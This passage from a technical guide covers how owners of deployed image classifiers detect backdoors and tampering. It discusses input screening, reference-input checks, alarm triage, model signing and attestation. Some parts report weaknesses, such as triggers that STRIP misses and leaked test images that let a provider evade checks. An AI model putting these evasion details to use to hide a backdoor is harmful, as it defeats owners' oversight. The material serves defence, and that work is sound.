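If a search before deployment finds nothing, the customer can still screen each incoming image while the model is in use and hold back any that seem to contain a trigger. Unlike a test on clean images, screening covers images that contain the trigger, provided that an attacker uses it.

The usual approach is to alter the picture and see how the model's answer changes. STRIP repeatedly perturbs a picture and measures how much the predicted class varies. A strong trigger keeps forcing the same answer, so unusually little variation is suspicious. SCALE-UP multiplies the pixel values and looks for labels that don't change. TeCo, which Liu and others published in 2023, needs only the model's predicted labels. It applies several kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, and records how strong each must be to change the label. The required strengths are fairly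 similar for a clean picture but tend to differ more for one with a trigger, since one kind of corruption may destroy the trigger while another leaves it intact.

The customer has to set the threshold using clean pictures, because no pictures with the trigger are available. If the threshold holds back 5% of clean pictures, a service that receives 10,000 a day will hold back about 500 every day, and this may continue for years before an attacker sends the first picture with the trigger.

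Even at false alarm rates of up to 5%, the results depend heavily on the backdoor. In a comparison listed by Popovic and colleagues, STRIP detected 89% of patch triggers and 92% of blended ones on CIFAR-10, but only 10% of colour filters. It detected none of the patches that work on a single class of image, probably because perturbing the picture also disturbs the features the trigger depends on. On handwritten digits, it detected 83% of patches and none of the blended triggers. A customer who chose STRIP for its results on patches could have little protection against an attacker who used a different trigger.

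Screening also can't replace a test of the model before deployment. Berta and colleagues tried to turn SCALE-UP into such a test by combining its scores over a set of images that contained no known triggers. The resulting test had a J between 0.07 and 0.50, even with the threshold and combining method that suited it best. On the same models, their own comparison with ordinary test images had a J between 0.86 and 1.00.

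## Running the check and acting on an alarm

An owner with a trusted original needs none of these substitutes, as long as the stored images and outputs are intact. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, joint guidance from security agencies in eight countries, recommends testing a model at the start and periodically afterwards, and warns that any comparison is invalid if the reference data are also compromised. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) first published the guidance in October 2025 and last updated it in March 2026.

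### What to store with each image

Any difference between the recording and the test can change a label, so the owner should store enough detail to repeat the recording exactly. For a traffic-sign reader, the entry for one reference input might contain the following.

| Item | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Image file, byte for byte, and its hash | PNG, 224 × 224 pixels | To confirm that nobody has edited or re-saved the image |
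| Preprocessing | No resizing, pixel values divided by 255 | To tell a new image loader from a new model |
| Model version and hash of the weights | Version 3.2 | To match the output to the right model |
| Environment | GPU type, library versions, 32-bit arithmetic, batches of one | To repeat the run with the trusted original |
| Recorded output | "Stop", with scores for all 43 classes | To compare with the deployed model's answer |
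| Calibration result | Same label in 300 of 300 sessions | To judge how surprising a change is |
| History | Sent once, on 3 March, to provider A | To know who may have seen the image |

The owner should record the scores even if the deployed service returns only labels. After an alarm, the scores show how close each image already was to changing label.

The people who can change the deployed model should not be able to change these records. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), by the US National Security Agency and other agencies, recommends archiving a hash and an encrypted copy of every release in a tamper-proof place. The encryption keys belong somewhere else, so that nobody can get both the copy and the keys from one location. The guidance also recommends requiring two people for access to the weights. The same rule suits reference inputs, because anyone who can edit a recorded output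 can make an altered model pass. Bai and colleagues leave storage to a trusted third party, which gives images to anyone who wants to run a check.

### When to test, and with how many images

The owner should run the first test right after deployment, to catch mistakes or tampering from the upload. They should test again after every update, every move to new hardware and every security incident at the provider, with regular tests in between.

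For the same number of queries, frequent small runs find tampering sooner than occasional large ones. Suppose tampering changes 5% of labels and a single changed label triggers the alarm. The owner would find the tampering after an average of 3.7 days by testing 70 new images once a week, but after two days by testing ten new images a day. Irregular times are better than a fixed hour, because some hardware faults appear only at certain temperatures or loads, and an attacker can prepare more easily for a predictable test.

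Five to ten sensitive inputs were enough in most published tests when a single changed label raised the alarm, so an owner with a higher threshold needs more. Twenty per run is a reasonable start, and the owner can adjust the number after measuring how often the set detects altered copies of the model. To get the 1% bound for ordinary pictures as well, the owner can send a random sample of 300 ordinary photographs after deployment and after each update.

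### Reusing images or keeping them secret

Reusing the same images makes runs comparable. If the deployment is deterministic, any difference between Monday's answers and Tuesday's means that the deployment has changed. With new images every day, part of the difference comes from the choice of images. If an altered model changes each label with a probability of 30%, ten new images will usually produce between one and five changed labels, so a fall from five to two does not indicate that the model has changed again.

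But whoever runs the service sees the images each time they are used. In Bai and colleagues' leak test, described earlier, detection with the 1,000 leaked IBSF images fell to zero, while detection with unseen images fell by only about 10%. This happened both with a backdoor and with tampering that degraded the model's answers on individual images.

Each run in that test used a single image. If the detection rate fell by ten percentage points, for instance from 65% to 55%, seven unseen images would detect as much as five did before the leak, assuming that images react independently. Replacing leaked images therefore restores most of the protection, at least with IBSF.

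Other methods may not recover as well. Wang and colleagues, who developed PublicCheck, report that after a leak of 1,000 images per class, more than 80% of the 2019 method's images failed to expose an altered model, making them about as weak as random training images. They report that leaks of up to 2,000 images per class affected fewer than 2% of PublicCheck's test images.

Replacing images doesn't help if the provider can identify the new ones too. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* found in November 2026 that sensitive inputs mostly lose their advantage over ordinary images when the provider can recognise them. An owner who distrusts the provider should therefore use several hundred ordinary photographs, newly taken and never published, rather than depend on a handful of sensitive inputs.

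The owner can keep two sets of reference images. One is a fixed set of 20 images that goes into every run and shows whether anything has changed since the last one. The other contains images that are each used only once. Suppose half of the single-use images change label and none of the fixed ones do. If images in both sets are equally likely to change label, and do so independently, this would happen by chance about once in a million runs, so somebody has probably altered the model in a way that keeps the labels of the fixed images the same.

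Ten one-use images a day add up to 3,650 a year. Building that many with IBSF would take about four hours for ResNet50 on ImageNet. An owner who trusts the provider can instead reuse images until the model changes, an image proves unstable or somebody gains access to the records.

### Letting outside parties verify a model

Customers may also want to check a model without relying on the provider's word. Wang and colleagues designed PublicCheck for this, and an independent server manages the images.

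1. The developer sends the server the model and an encrypted sample of data similar to the training data. The developer gives the decryption key to the broker who sells access to the model.
2. The broker uses the key to start the process but never sees the weights or the data. The server decrypts the data and builds a large pool of images with the original model's labels.
3. The provider deploys the model.
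4. A customer who has paid for access gets about seven images and their labels from the server, and sends the images to the service as ordinary queries.
5. If any label differs from the server's, the customer treats the model as changed.

A customer uses each image once, within a limited time. Wang and colleagues suggest limiting each client to, for example, ten checks a day, to slow down anyone collecting images.

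Brokers, customers and the provider can all run the check, and anyone who doubts an alarm can ask for new images and repeat the check. However, they all have to trust the server, which holds the model, the data and the answers. The daily limit is also fairly loose. A single client running ten checks a day, with seven images each, could collect 1,000 images in 15 days. Raising the alarm at one mismatch works only if the server's labels are stable in the provider's environment.

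### Working through an alarm

Suppose the owner of the traffic-sign reader has set the alarm at three changed labels, and then 9 of the 20 sensitive inputs and 2 of 300 ordinary photographs get new labels. If wrong labels could hurt someone, the owner should save the altered copy, switch to a known good one and investigate afterwards. Otherwise, the owner can start with the explanations that are easiest to check.

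The owner saves all the answers, with the time and any details about the server, and sends the same images again. In this example the same nine sensitive inputs change, so the cause is persistent. If the changes had disappeared, the cause could have been an intermittent hardware fault, or the service might spread its work over several machines, only one of which runs an altered copy. If one machine in ten is altered and each run goes to a machine at random, the owner needs 44 runs for a 99% chance of reaching the altered one.

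Next, the owner checks the trusted original's hash and runs that model in the provider's environment to see whether the environment alone explains the alarm. Here, all 20 labels match the record, so the cause is somewhere else. An owner who can't use the provider's machines can rent similar ones, but the result is less certain because small differences may remain.

An authorised update is another harmless explanation for an alarm. NCSC-NZ advises organisations to keep a registry of tested and approved model versions. The owner can compare the deployed model's outputs with those recorded for every version in the registry. In the example, no version matches.

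The owner then compares hashes of the weights in the file and in memory with those of the trusted original. A different file hash proves that the file has changed, but not why. If only the weights in memory differ, somebody may have flipped a bit, or the software may convert weights as it loads them. The owner can tell which by loading the trusted original with the same software and hashing it in memory. If all the hashes match, the cause lies outside the weights, for example in the image loader, the code around the model or the chip's arithmetic.

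Restoring a known good copy destroys evidence, so the owner should first save the altered model, including the weights in memory if possible. The NSA recommends preparing automated rollbacks to the last known good state, with a person overseeing them. After restoring the model, the owner runs the check again. If the alarm continues, at least part of the cause is outside the model file. If the alarm stops but returns a week later, the attacker probably still has access.

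An owner who has the altered copy can look for a backdoor much more effectively than by querying the model. Subtracting the original weights shows what changed. Compression leaves rounded or zero weights throughout the network, the kind of Trojan attack described earlier changes mainly the last layers, and a Rowhammer attack may change a single bit. These differences don't prove intent, and unauthorised fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can look much like backdoor training.

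NSA also recommends logging the model's inputs and outputs. An owner who has kept customers' images can run them through both models and examine every image on which the two disagree. If an attacker has already used the backdoor, images with the trigger should be among those. If the attacker hasn't used it yet, or the logs don't include the images, the owner has to search for the trigger with the methods in the previous section. The owner should also replace every reference input that the attacker might have seen.

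### What the pattern of changes suggests

An owner who can't inspect the weights has to infer the cause of an alarm from the pattern of changed answers. Each cause tends to produce a certain pattern, but most patterns have more than one possible cause.

| Likely cause | Typical pattern | Why the evidence is weak |
|---|---|---|
| New processor or library | The same few images change in every run, all very close to a boundary | Mild tampering changes these images first too |
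| New image-loading software | Photographs that the service has to unpack or resize change more than lossless ones of the right size | A backdoor can change as many ordinary photographs |
| Hardware fault that comes and goes | Labels change in one run but not the next, and some scores may be infinite or invalid | One altered machine among several also gives changes that come and go |
| Authorised update, or return to an old version | Many changes, but the answers match another approved version | An altered copy of that version could match as well |
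| Compression or light fine-tuning | Many sensitive inputs change but few ordinary photographs, and probabilities shift slightly on most images | A backdoor can do the same |
| Replacement with another model | Most sensitive inputs change, and a noticeable share of ordinary photographs | Heavy retraining has the same effect |
| Bit flip that ruins accuracy | A large share of ordinary photographs change | Broken preprocessing has the same effect |
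| Backdoor | Many sensitive inputs change, and anywhere from almost none to a fifth of ordinary photographs | Compression can do the same, and a shared new label may only reflect which boundary the images were near |
| Very small targeted change | One or two sensitive inputs change | So can a new processor |

These patterns are inferred mainly from how each cause works, and there is little direct evidence for them. The closest is Bai and colleagues' finding that the 2019 method and PublicCheck detected subtle alterations aimed at individual images much less often than pruning, bit flips, or BadNets and Trojan backdoors. Very few changes therefore weakly suggest a subtle alteration. In the traffic-sign example, the two changes among 300 ordinary photographs make a replaced model or a severely damaging bit flip unlikely, but they don't help distinguish compression from a backdoor.

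The probability of each cause also depends on how common it is. Suppose a provider moves the model to different processors ten times a year, while the owner expects a backdoor once in a hundred years. Even if a pattern is 20 times as likely after a backdoor as after a change of processor, the change of processor is still 50 times as probable. The owner should therefore rule out a change of environment by running the trusted original, however suspicious the pattern looks.

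### What signatures, secure boot and attestation add

A hash covers every weight, including those that no reference input tests, and a digital signature also identifies who vouches for the hash. The developer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, offers a tool that signs models of any format and size. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced its first full version in April 2025 in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*. OpenSSF notes that the team deploying a model is usually not the team that trained it, so the deploying team needs a way to check what it has received.

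A verified signature confirms that a model is the one its creators signed, not that it is exactly what they intended, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) claims. NCSC-NZ likewise cautions that hashes and signatures check data only against their source and don't reveal changes made before publication. A model that acquired a backdoor in training can therefore have a valid signature.

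Signed records of how a model was made could narrow this gap. Google (2025) wants to extend signing to datasets and build tamper-proof records that people and machines can read, which could automate much of the work of responding to a compromise. *Signing ML Artifacts* (Coalition for Secure AI, 2025) has the same goal. The records would help an owner trace where an alteration entered, but they would not prove that the training data were harmless.

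Secure boot protects the machine that runs the model. NSA's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) covers the version in UEFI, the firmware standard that most modern PCs and servers use to start up. Secure Boot checks each startup program against trusted certificates or stored hashes, and blocks those on a deny list. Electronic Design's *Secure Tomorrow's Data Centers with Platform Firmware Resiliency* describes a chain of checks in which a trusted hardware component verifies the first piece of firmware, and further checks follow in sequence up to the core of the operating system. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018), from the US standards institute NIST, also covers detecting unauthorised firmware changes and recovering from them.

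Secure boot's chain of checks normally stops before the model file, so a machine can start with genuine software and then load an altered model unless the owner configures that software to verify the model too. Secure boot also doesn't protect against bits that flip after startup. It may itself be misconfigured or vulnerable, and Collins (2025) reports in *NSA Releases Guidance to Mitigate UEFI Secure Boot Vulnerabilities* that the NSA guidance addresses both problems.

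An owner elsewhere can't see the result of a secure boot, but can use remote attestation to check the machine's state. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out a general design in an informational document, not a standard, for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). A machine produces evidence about its state, a verifier judges the evidence against a policy, and a third party, here the model's owner, uses the verdict to decide whether to trust the machine.

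In hardware attestation, the evidence is signed with a key protected by a chip and usually includes hashes of the software the machine has loaded. If it also includes a hash of the weights, a dishonest provider can no longer easily pass off the hash of an untouched file as that of the weights in use. Birkholz and colleagues specify how to check that evidence is fresh, because the machine may have changed since an old report was made.

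With attestation, the owner still has to trust the chip's maker and the verifier. Attestation doesn't show that the attested machine answered a particular query unless the system links the answer to the attestation. It would also miss a faulty chip or a Rowhammer attack after the measurement, so the owner still has reason to send reference inputs.

NSA wrote its deployment advice for organisations that run AI systems themselves, not for those that use systems others have deployed. An owner whose model runs at a provider has to get the provider to agree to these protections. NCSC-NZ suggests writing security requirements, including audit rights, into the contract. The owner can also require notice of every update and hardware change, which would help resolve many alarms quickly.
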